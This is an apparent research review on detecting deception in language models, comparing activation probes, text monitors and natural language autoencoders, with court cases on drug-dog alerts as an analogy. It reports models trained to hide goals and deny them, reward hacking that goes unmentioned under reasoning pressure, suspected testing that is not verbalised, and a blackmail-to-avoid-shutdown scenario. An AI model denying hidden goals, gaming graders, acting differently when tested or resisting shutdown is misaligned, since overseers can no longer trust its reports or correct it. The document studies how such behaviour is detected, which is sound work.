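A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, so that they know what the flaw is. The team used eight, all based on one Qwen model. Each pursued a hidden goal and denied it when asked. One steered business customers towards renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company.

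In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them was telling the truth. The team removed the models' written reasoning so that both sets of transcripts had the same form. The axial probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUC of 99.5%. At one threshold, it caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones.

No detector could do this from the text of the denial alone. If both models write the text T equally often, then by Bayes' rule

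odds of a lie after reading T = odds before × P(T | lie) / P(T | honest) = odds before × 1.

Reading the denial doesn't change the probability that it is a lie, so the mutual information between the text and the label is zero and the AUC is 50%. A more perceptive reader or a richer vocabulary would not raise the AUC.

This limit is different from lacking a name for the evidence. An image generator can leave a pixel trace in the image file that anyone with the right software can measure, even if nobody can describe it by looking at the image. The evidence that a denial is false is missing from the transcript, though it would be easy to put into words. The Bird Labs model stated its goal in nearly all of its written reasoning before the team removed it.

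An investigator who could talk to the Bird Labs model wouldn't need its activations either. In a separate check, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to business customers' questions about chips, and in none of 159 answers to customers on the free plan. The test therefore shows the value of access to the model, but not that the activations contain anything people couldn't express.

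Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, makes the general point with a short proof. Activations A result from a fixed calculation on everything the model has read, O, so anyone who knows O and the calculation can work out A. It follows that

I(Y; A | O) = 0,

which means that activations add no information about the label Y once O is known. In the side-task test, the text monitors were missing part of O, namely the instructions. In the denial test, they didn't know which model's calculation had produced the text. A probe can still help a reader who has all the text but limited computing power, much as decrypting a message does.

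A probe could also pick up differences between two models' activations that are unrelated to lying. The Bird Labs model is a partial control, because it has the goal only when its instructions say that the user is a business customer. For business customers, the probe separated the model's false denials of the goal from its honest denials of other goals with an AUC of 99.7%. For customers on the free plan, denying the Bird Labs goal was no longer a lie, and the AUC fell to 75%. The probe was therefore responding mostly to whether the goal was active, though if it had responded to nothing else, the AUC for free-plan customers would have been 50%.

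Results for the other eight models were more mixed. Five had AUCs between 90.4% and 99.7%, two were just above 80%, and the lowest was 63%. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies. Asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" was much simpler and did about as well overall (median AUC 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe).

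The model with the lowest score had learned to answer maths questions wrongly in English and to deny doing so. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of this earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUC rose from 63% to 93%. They suggest that without the example, the model may not have believed it had the goal of answering wrongly, in which case its denial wasn't a lie. A separate tool, which translates activations into answers, also did worst on this model. But the explanation is hard to test, because any lie a probe misses could be attributed to a missing belief.

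Text monitors can also fail if they make the same false statements as the model. The team asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model, every probe separated truthful from deceptive answers with an AUC of at least 98%. A monitor with the same censorship would miss these falsehoods. But a Claude model labeled the answers by judging their text, so the evidence was available to a reader who knew the facts.

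### When internal access added little

Earlier in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had reached a much less favourable conclusion about probes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) first tested detectors on models prompted to lie, then on 13 model organisms that had learned to lie in training. Seven of the eight models in *Telling FIBS* come from these 13.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
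|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier using yes/no probabilities for 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

The figures are median balanced accuracies, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82% on the trained lies when it read the models' reasoning and answers as text. This comparison favours the text monitor, because the team kept only lies where the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

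The probes failed partly because their thresholds, set on ordinary conversations, no longer suited the scores. Both probes still had a median AUROC of 75% on the trained lies, so they ranked many cases correctly. Training also seems to have changed what the second probe could detect, since its balanced accuracy was still 85% when a prompt, rather than training, produced one of the same behaviours, a secret assumption about the user's sex.

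Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 94% for their axial probe on the seven shared models. Their single-layer linear probes had medians between 74% and 86% at the deeper layers, so the axial probe's more elaborate design accounts for much of the improvement. But for this comparison, they left the models' reasoning, which included the hidden goal, in the transcript. They didn't test a text monitor that read this reasoning, though one could have found the goal there too.

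Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model writing down what it is doing, and training can discourage that. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During that run, hacking-related wording fell by 61%, while the share of tricks for gaming its scoring that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

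Access to a model's internals has also given mixed results in audits, where an AI agent investigates the model for problems. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite *AuditBench* (2026) as a case where this access gave the agent no advantage. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in medical models. All three internal methods helped it find biases about race, but one of them, which alters a model's activations to change its behaviour, lowered the agent's recovery score for biases about age by 0.21.

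In the same study, the auditing agent without internal access did better on models that mentioned their bias in words more often (correlation 0.79), which suggests that text is enough when a model often states its bias. An auditor with access to activations can nearly always read the text too, so the useful measure is how much activations add to the text.

### From a good score to a useful alarm

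Gao measured this in four settings. The text-based detectors used word patterns, and in two settings they also used another language model's predictions. The table shows the share of positive cases caught at thresholds that were fixed before the final test and meant to allow 5% false alarms.

| What the detector predicts | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 38% | 50% | 64% |
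| Whether a model will refuse a request | 61% | 72% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will follow instructions planted in a tool's output | 5% | 5% | 3% |

Activations helped in the first two settings but not in the third. The fourth, predicting whether an agent would fail at tasks on a website, had too few examples to set a threshold.

A high AUROC can be misleading, as the third setting shows. The probe with the highest AUROC there, 92.2%, averaged the activations over the whole request. At the 5% threshold, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions at least once in ten attempts. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% for the main activation probe and 20.0% for both the combined detector and the text detector, so the shift between calibration and test affected text as well as activations. Gao treats the results as tentative because the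 setting had fewer than the required 40 positive cases.

The number of examples matters because a strict threshold depends on rare, high-scoring harmless cases. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases, the true false alarm rate will exceed 5% only if all m scores fall in the lowest 95% of harmless scores, which has a probability of 0.95^m. This probability is below 5% only when m is at least 59, and the website setting had 23 harmless cases.

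False alarms also add up over a long task. The Qwen agent's honest runs on BashArena lasted 78 steps on average. If a detector had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each step, a 78-step run would have a 54% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁷⁸). Real false alarms probably cluster in a few runs, which would lower that figure. Hollinsworth and colleagues also chose each detector's 1% threshold using the harmless steps in the test itself, so their recall figures don't show how well a threshold would work on new tasks. They acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in practice.

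### Longer inputs than in training

Google DeepMind faced a different kind of shift when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations, mostly from short requests. They chose thresholds that minimised a weighted error, in which flagging ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missing an attack. The probes then had to handle inputs of up to a million tokens, in which ordinary code surrounded the harmful request.

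| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, learned weighting of tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

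The result in the first row comes from averaging scores across tokens. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request each score +4, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. With 20 other tokens, the average is 1.5. With 9,980 other tokens, it is −0.99, and the probe misses the request. Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this but gives a long input more chances to trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, an input of a million harmless tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

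The ten-token window was a compromise between these two designs. Another remedy was to train an attention probe directly on long inputs, which cut the share of attacks it missed to 1.3% but raised the cost of training 22-fold. Both remedies required someone to notice the problem. The text monitor handled long inputs without changes, probably because it had learned to read long documents in general.

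It also missed fewer deliberately disguised requests, 20.7% compared with 42.5% for the ten-token probe. Overall, the weighted error was 2.04% for Flash, 2.64% for the ten-token probe, and 3.71% for Flash Lite, a smaller language model.

Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining the two kinds of detector. The probe classifies requests that it scores very high or very low, and passes the rest, about 8%, to Flash. This gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Because the highest-scoring requests never reach the language model, the users who sent them are the least likely to get a reason.

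## Putting activations into English

When a probe flags a lie, it outputs a number that doesn't show what the probe detected. Translating the activations into ordinary language might give investigators something they can read and check. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method for doing this, called the natural language autoencoder (NLA).

### How the translation works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in the slot where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, V(h) the description and R(V(h))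 the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise

L = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

over activations from a large collection of texts. Nobody has to label what an activation means, because the original activation serves as the correct answer.

This loss doesn't require readable English, since gibberish would work just as well if the reconstructor could decode it. In some early training runs, the text did become garbled while the reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and guesses what a language model would be attending to at the end of it. Later training penalises the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. To check for hidden codes, the team paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the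 information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − R(V(h))|²) / (average of |h − m|²)

Here m is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always guessing m gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

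The FVE weights differences between activations by their size, but a detector may need only one small difference, so the FVE doesn't show that a detector using the descriptions loses 20% to 40% of its accuracy. Suppose activations vary independently by topic, with a variance of 9, and by whether the model is lying, with a variance of 1. A description that conveys only the topic has an FVE of 0.9 but is useless for catching lies, while one that conveys only whether the model is lying has an FVE of 0.1 and lets a detector catch every lie.

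Results from real models also suggest that a model with a lower FVE can have more informative descriptions. Of the three Claude models tested, Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

### Suspicions that the model did not state

Developers want to know when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such suspicions in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each response, had the NLA describe the activation at each one, and counted the response as "aware" if a grading model found a suspicion of testing in any of the 50 descriptions. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware. On seven of those 10, the model never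 mentioned a test in its own words.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports flag rates of 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, 26% on a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% on real conversations. Checking 50 descriptions per response gives many chances for a false alarm, but false alarms can't easily explain the two higher rates, because the same rule flagged so few real conversations.

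The team also tried to change how strongly the model suspected it was being tested. The measured rate rose when they added a pattern associated with testing to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them.

The measure also misses some suspicions. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands.

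Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that these experiments don't show what the model believes (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). An internal state that tracked artificial wording or exam-style formatting would respond to the same changes in the same way. The experiments therefore support the claim that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but "the model thinks it is being tested" is an interpretation of that difference.

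A model that marks the prompts it classifies as evaluations would provide a better test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. On a set of harmful requests, telling the model in its instructions that the conversation was an evaluation raised the share of answers containing the sign from 5.0% to 94.3%.

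Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the model's earlier activations. They used ten probes, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about an activation), and a method that converts activations into likely words. None reliably did better than chance. The team didn't test NLAs, so it's still unknown how well NLAs perform on labelled cases of this kind. The probes failed even though they output only scores, so the difficulty isn't just in putting activations into words.

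Even this label is open to Šekrst and Geld's objection. When it wasn't told it was being evaluated, the model marked 99.7% of its answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions but only 5.0% of its answers to the harmful requests. It may have learned to recognise exam questions more than tests in general.

### Descriptions that fit without being true

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a rhyme about a hungry rabbit, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The team therefore reads descriptions for their themes and tries to confirm anything important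 by other means.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether true descriptions get better reconstruction scores than false ones. The test used an NLA for a small Qwen model and activations from 40 conversations. Denamganaï compared two descriptions of an activation by running both through the reconstructor. The winner was the description whose rebuilt activation was closer to the original.

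For each of the 40 conversations, the first test compared the NLA's own description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. It won all 320 comparisons. The second test compared it with copies altered to include a single false claim, such as one that changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Its win rate against these averaged only 60.2% over 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 points. The 95% interval, from 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected by chance.

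The size of the errors explains the difference. Making one claim in a description false increased the angle between the rebuilt activation and the original by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and using a description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The score therefore penalised rewording a true description far more than making one of its claims false.

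Denamganaï's experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true, which is doubtful because NLAs often invent details. If a rival description replaces a claim that was already false, neither version should win, and such cases would pull the result towards 50%. The experiment also covers only claims about the conversation, which anyone with the transcript could check. Claims about the model's intentions might be easier or harder to tell apart.

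*How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives more direct evidence that good reconstruction doesn't require truth. The researchers replaced Claude's initial summaries with entirely implausible statements, then trained the NLA as usual. Although 99.3% of the finished NLA's statements were implausible, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as the normal version (an FVE of 0.68 compared with 0.70, according to Denamganaï's account of the experiment). The share of the normal version's statements that a language model judged plausible also fell during the later training, from 21% to 7.6%. Nobody has established how reliable that judge is, but the comparison between the two NLAs is striking even if the judge was too strict.

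Šekrst and Geld explain why this can happen. They imagine a two-part description of a state. The first part is that the state becomes active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the state, in which case the second could be true, false or missing without affecting the score. In their terms, reconstruction tests whether a description identifies a state, not whether it correctly explains what the state does.

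A detector may only need descriptions that help identify when the model is behaving unusually. If they mention a test much more often at those times, an operator can use the word "test" as a cue, even if the underlying state is a response to exam formatting. But the description would then be a poor reason for the alarm, because someone who took it literally would misunderstand what triggered it.

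Researchers can test what a state does by changing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. The model switched to a new rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld want researchers to run checks like this on a sample of the claims about what a state does, and to label untested claims as hypotheses. They point out that independent evidence is hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, the main things auditors want NLAs to reveal.

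### When the description helps more than the text

Translating activations into English doesn't always lose useful information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had the language model Qwen3-8B guess the age group of bloggers, the historical period of book excerpts, and the native language of people writing essays in English. Qwen read either the text or only NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from that text. They worded each question in 32 ways, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

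As Gao's proof implies, the activations can't contain more information about the author than the text does. But Qwen's activations apparently contained inferences about the author that Qwen couldn't report when asked directly. The descriptions put these into a form it could use, much as decrypting a message makes it readable. A stronger model needs less of this help, and Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read only the text.

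The verbaliser may also add its own inferences. It is a full language model, so it can guess the author's background from an activation that reveals roughly what the text was about. The description would still help a detector, but it would no longer be a report of what the original model had worked out.

More training didn't reliably make the descriptions more useful. Scores on every main evaluation improved during the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying an author's historical period or the method behind a maths answer, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation.

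They also tried rewarding true claims directly, using another language model as the judge. When they did this throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims but became vague, using phrases such as "cultural participation" instead of specific details. Adding the reward only for a final 50 rounds made the claims more accurate with little loss of detail. A developer who wants true descriptions apparently has to reward truth separately, and stop before the NLA learns to avoid mistakes by being vague.

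### Measuring the loss against a probe

To measure how much accuracy a detector loses when activations are translated into English, researchers can give a probe and a verbaliser the same activations and question. *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) makes this comparison with an independently developed method that closely resembles the NLA. The method describes activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B in up to 128 tokens of text. For each of six yes-or-no questions, GPT-5 answered from the description, while a linear probe answered from the activation itself. The table shows the results for activations at the last token of each text.

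| Question about the text | Probe | Description read by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is it about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is it singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probe scored higher than the descriptions on every question, by 2.7 to 48.8 points. Using all the tokens instead of the last one narrowed some gaps and widened others. On singular and plural, for example, the probe scored 96.7% and the descriptions 63.4%.

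The verbaliser scored near chance on language because Chalnev had trained it only on English. A version trained on several languages reached 78.5%, still 21 points below the probe. Putting activations into English can lose accuracy because of how the verbaliser was trained, even when people have names for the property, as they do for languages and everything else in the table.

In an even clearer example, Chalnev took activations from just before the model answered arithmetic problems such as multiplication. For two-digit answers, a probe could always identify the first digit, so the activations contained that information. The descriptions contained that digit 52% of the time and never gave the exact answer. They mostly mentioned common numbers such as 5, 10 or 12, whatever the problem.

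This comparison favours the probe in one respect. Chalnev trained a separate probe for each question using labelled examples, while the verbaliser wrote its description without access to the questions. Much of what a short description leaves out may be easy to put into words. GPT-5 may also have missed clues in the descriptions.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood removed some of these differences by training a simple classifier on the words of the descriptions, with the same labels and data splits as the probe. The descriptions came from two of the NLAs that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. Each model answered survey questions with and without some form of pressure, such as a user's stated opinion. The classifier identified the model's answer with an AUROC of 0.992 and the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of 0.814. It was much worse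 at detecting whether the pressure had changed the answer, with an AUROC of 0.601 or below.

On that last question, probes on the same activations scored 0.06 to 0.28 higher than the descriptions. In one case, a probe using a single number from the activation reached 0.765, compared with 0.577 for the descriptions. The descriptions scored between 0.829 and 0.920 on another dataset, but that dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, so the classifier may have benefited from repeated wording. Sood's classifier uses only words and word pairs, so it could miss something a careful reader would notice.

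However, language models may not read carefully. Sood planted a special word in every description of a changed answer and in no others, and a language-model judge still failed to use it. An auditor who has such a judge read thousands of descriptions can't rule out a signal just because the judge doesn't report one.

To find out why the descriptions left out the effect of the pressure, Sood added a sentence to each one saying whether the pressure had swayed the model. True sentences didn't help the reconstructor any more than false ones. Training therefore didn't reward the verbaliser for including this fact, even though it is easy to state in English.

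In some tests, a verbal method has matched or beaten a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues used both a probe and an activation oracle to try to separate true from false denials of hidden goals. The oracle did better than the probe on three of eight models, worse on one and about equally well on four. It had an advantage because it received far more activations than the probe, from all 64 layers at every token. But the result suggests that a verbaliser loses less when it is given a specific question and enough of the activations.

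### Finding the question

Chalnev concludes that someone who already knows the question should train a probe. Descriptions are more useful to an investigator who doesn't yet know what to ask. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Nobody would have trained a probe for "the user is secretly Russian" without some reason to suspect it, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began to write it and, in one case, before anything in the user's message suggested it. The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

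Anthropic also tested NLAs in an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. These habits all came from a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the system that graded the model. An AI agent had to find that motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools. The NLA helped the agent see what the habits had in common, but didn't help it find many more of them.

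An auditor can also use an NLA to describe how further training has changed a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's original activations from its activations after further training, then had an NLA describe the difference. With models trained to conceal a secret word, this revealed the word in most cases. On models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour from training on narrow data, such as bad medical advice, it did better than a method without access to the model's internals but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

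An NLA generates around 500 tokens for every activation it describes, while a probe needs only a quick calculation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to use an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An investigator could use an NLA on a few suspicious transcripts to find out what to look for, then train a probe to check for it in all the transcripts.

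### New words for machine concepts

An NLA can only use the vocabulary it has learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be in a form the model can't express, such as a secret trigger someone has trained into it. If a concept has no name in English, a translator has to approximate it with existing words or leave it out.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed a different approach in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that people should invent new words, or neologisms, for the concepts they don't share. They add each new word to a model's vocabulary and use examples of the concept to train only the list of numbers that represents the word. In their demonstrations, one new word gave users better control over the length of answers, and another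 made repeated answers more varied.

Both of those concepts already had rough names in English, so the demonstrations show that a model can learn a new word from people but leave open whether the reverse is possible. In later work with Oyvind Tafjord, the team asked models to explain what their new words meant. They tested each explanation by substituting it for the word in a prompt and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations passed even though they contained terms that seem unrelated to the concept, so an explanation that works for a model may not help a person understand the concept.

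Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested whether people can learn concepts from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that separated the line of play it chose from worse lines it considered. They kept a direction only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, and if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples.

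Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves for those positions, then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set.

Four grandmasters are too few for a firm conclusion. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in sixteen. They may also have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. Similarly, doctors trying to learn sex differences from retinal photographs could learn a shortcut from the examples instead of the intended feature. Because the grandmasters learned from moves rather than definitions, a player could learn to use a concept without being able to explain it.

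## When a detector that gives no reasons has been trusted

Police relied on detectors that give no reasons, such as drug-detection dogs, long before anyone trained a probe. A dog sits down or scratches at a car door, and its handler reports an alert. The dog can't explain what it smelled or how sure it is. Officers still search cars because of such alerts, so judges have had to decide what makes an alert trustworthy.

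### A dog's alert as grounds for a search

US courts normally expect police to give reasons. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), reprinted in Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule*, the Supreme Court held that an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that justify a stop and frisk. A hunch isn't enough, even from an officer whose hunches are usually right. Searching a car without consent generally requires probable cause, a higher standard that the Court describes as a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime.

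In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Court had to decide whether a dog's alert can meet that standard. According to the opinion, which FindLaw publishes, Officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck in 2006 for an expired licence plate. Harris was shaking and refused to allow a search. Wheetley walked his dog, Aldo, around the truck, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the five drugs that Aldo had learned to detect. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, but Wheetley searched the truck and found nothing of interest.

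Florida's highest court ruled that the first search was unlawful. It wanted to see records of Aldo's work in the field, including how often he had alerted when there were no drugs, but Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that judges can presume an alert gives probable cause if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after a controlled test, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested its accuracy. The defendant can challenge the presumption by disputing the tests, the dog's results or the particular alert.

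The officer therefore still has to state facts, but they can be about the past performance of the dog, Aldo, and don't have to explain what Aldo noticed at the door handle.

Kagan preferred controlled tests, in which the examiner knows where the drugs are, because field records can leave out a dog's misses and make correct alerts look like mistakes. When a dog fails to alert, the officer usually doesn't search, so any drugs the dog missed go unrecorded. When a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may have smelled drugs that were too well hidden, or the odour of drugs that somebody had already removed.

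Kagan's point about missed drugs is hard to dispute, since a log of alerts can't include cars that nobody searched. Her point about lingering odour is weaker. She reasons that a dog recognises odour rather than drugs, so an alert to odour alone is correct. If so, finding no drugs in a car almost never proves the dog wrong. But a judge deciding about a search needs to know how often alerts lead to drugs or other evidence, and field records come closer to measuring that than training exercises do. Kagan accepts that field records may sometimes be relevant.

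The test results in the case were also limited. According to Aldo's training logs, he always found the hidden drugs and performed "satisfactorily", the higher of two grades, every day. But a dog that alerted at every vehicle would find all the hidden drugs too. To judge Aldo's accuracy, we also need to know how often he alerted at vehicles without drugs, and the opinion doesn't include that number. Harris's lawyers also questioned whether enough of the tests had been blind, meaning that the handler didn't know where the drugs were, but the Supreme Court didn't consider this because they hadn't raised it at the trial court.

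### When the handler expects an alert

Blind testing matters because a dog's handler may already have a belief about what is in the car. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) had 18 teams, each made up of a handler and a drug or explosives dog, make eight short searches. No search area contained a target scent, so every alert was false. In half of the searches, the researchers told the handlers that a piece of paper marked the location of a scent. They also hid food and toys in half of the searches to attract the dogs.

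The handlers reported 225 alerts. According to an extract from the paper in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*, the total number of alerts didn't differ between conditions, but their locations did. Handlers called more alerts at the paper markers than at the hidden sausages and tennis balls. The handlers' beliefs therefore affected the location of alerts more than the dogs' interest did.

The dogs may have picked up cues from their handlers, or the handlers may have reported alerts that the dogs never gave. The experiment didn't show which happened, and a court that hears only the handler's testimony can't tell either.

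In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (2020), DeChant, Ford and Hall argued that working handlers are more often unsure than deceived. They had 20 professional and 39 sport teams search three areas, the third of which contained no target. Half of the handlers knew that there were two targets and that one area was empty, while the others knew neither fact. This knowledge made no significant difference to the number of false alerts.

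That result is less reassuring than it seems because the instructions may not have changed the handlers' beliefs. When asked afterwards, the informed handlers said they had expected a target in the third area about as much as the others had. Each professional group also had only ten teams.

The overall error rates are more worrying than the comparison. In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams gave a false alert. In the other two areas, they found the target 50% and 65% of the time. With only 20 teams, the true rate of false alerts could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, but even 19% is high for a detector whose alerts justify searches.

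### Rare targets

A dog with much better results can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a dog alerts at 90% of cars that contain drugs and 5% of cars that don't, and that one car in 100 contains drugs. Among 10,000 cars, 100 contain drugs and the dog alerts at 90 of them. It also alerts at 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 cars. The share of alerts that are true is

90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%.

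So about 85% of the drivers whose cars the police search after an alert are carrying nothing. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

Police don't choose cars at random, and if they choose well, the same dog's alerts are right far more often. If one car in five contains drugs, 82% of the alerts are true. A judge can learn from a certificate how the dog performed on test vehicles, but the chance that a given alert is right also depends on why the officer picked that car. The Supreme Court has declined to define "fair probability" as a percentage, so it's unclear whether 15% would be enough.

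An alert from this dog multiplies the odds of drugs by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18, because the dog is 18 times as likely to alert at a car with drugs as at one without. But if the handler's suspicion prompts the alert, the dog may alert at a car the handler suspects almost as often when it has no drugs as when it does, and the multiplier shrinks towards 1. The handler would then mistake their own suspicion for independent evidence.

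### Whether tested reliability is enough

Philosophers and computer scientists have debated the same trade-off for AI, mostly in medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and still don't fully understand how lithium works. Plausible theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong. London therefore gives more weight to accuracy verified for a specific task than to an explanation, and wants doctors to use black-box AI systems only for the tasks on which they have been tested.

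Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, base a similar view on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. They list four grounds for calling an algorithm reliable: formal checks and comparison with real results, stable behaviour when conditions vary, a history of successful or failed use, and the judgement of experts. In their view, a tool that explains an algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because users then need grounds for trusting the tool. They also argue that justified belief isn't enough to justify action, so a doctor may be justified in believing a reliable diagnosis and still need other reasons to operate.

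The standard objection to reliabilism is that a process has no single reliability, because it can be described in more than one way. Aldo's alert at Harris's door handle was an alert by a trained dog, by a dog whose certificate had expired, and at the truck of a man its handler already suspected. Each description could have a different error rate, and reliabilism gives no rule for choosing among them. Durán and Jongsma's second ground, stable behaviour under varied conditions, helps only with the conditions that testers chose to vary.

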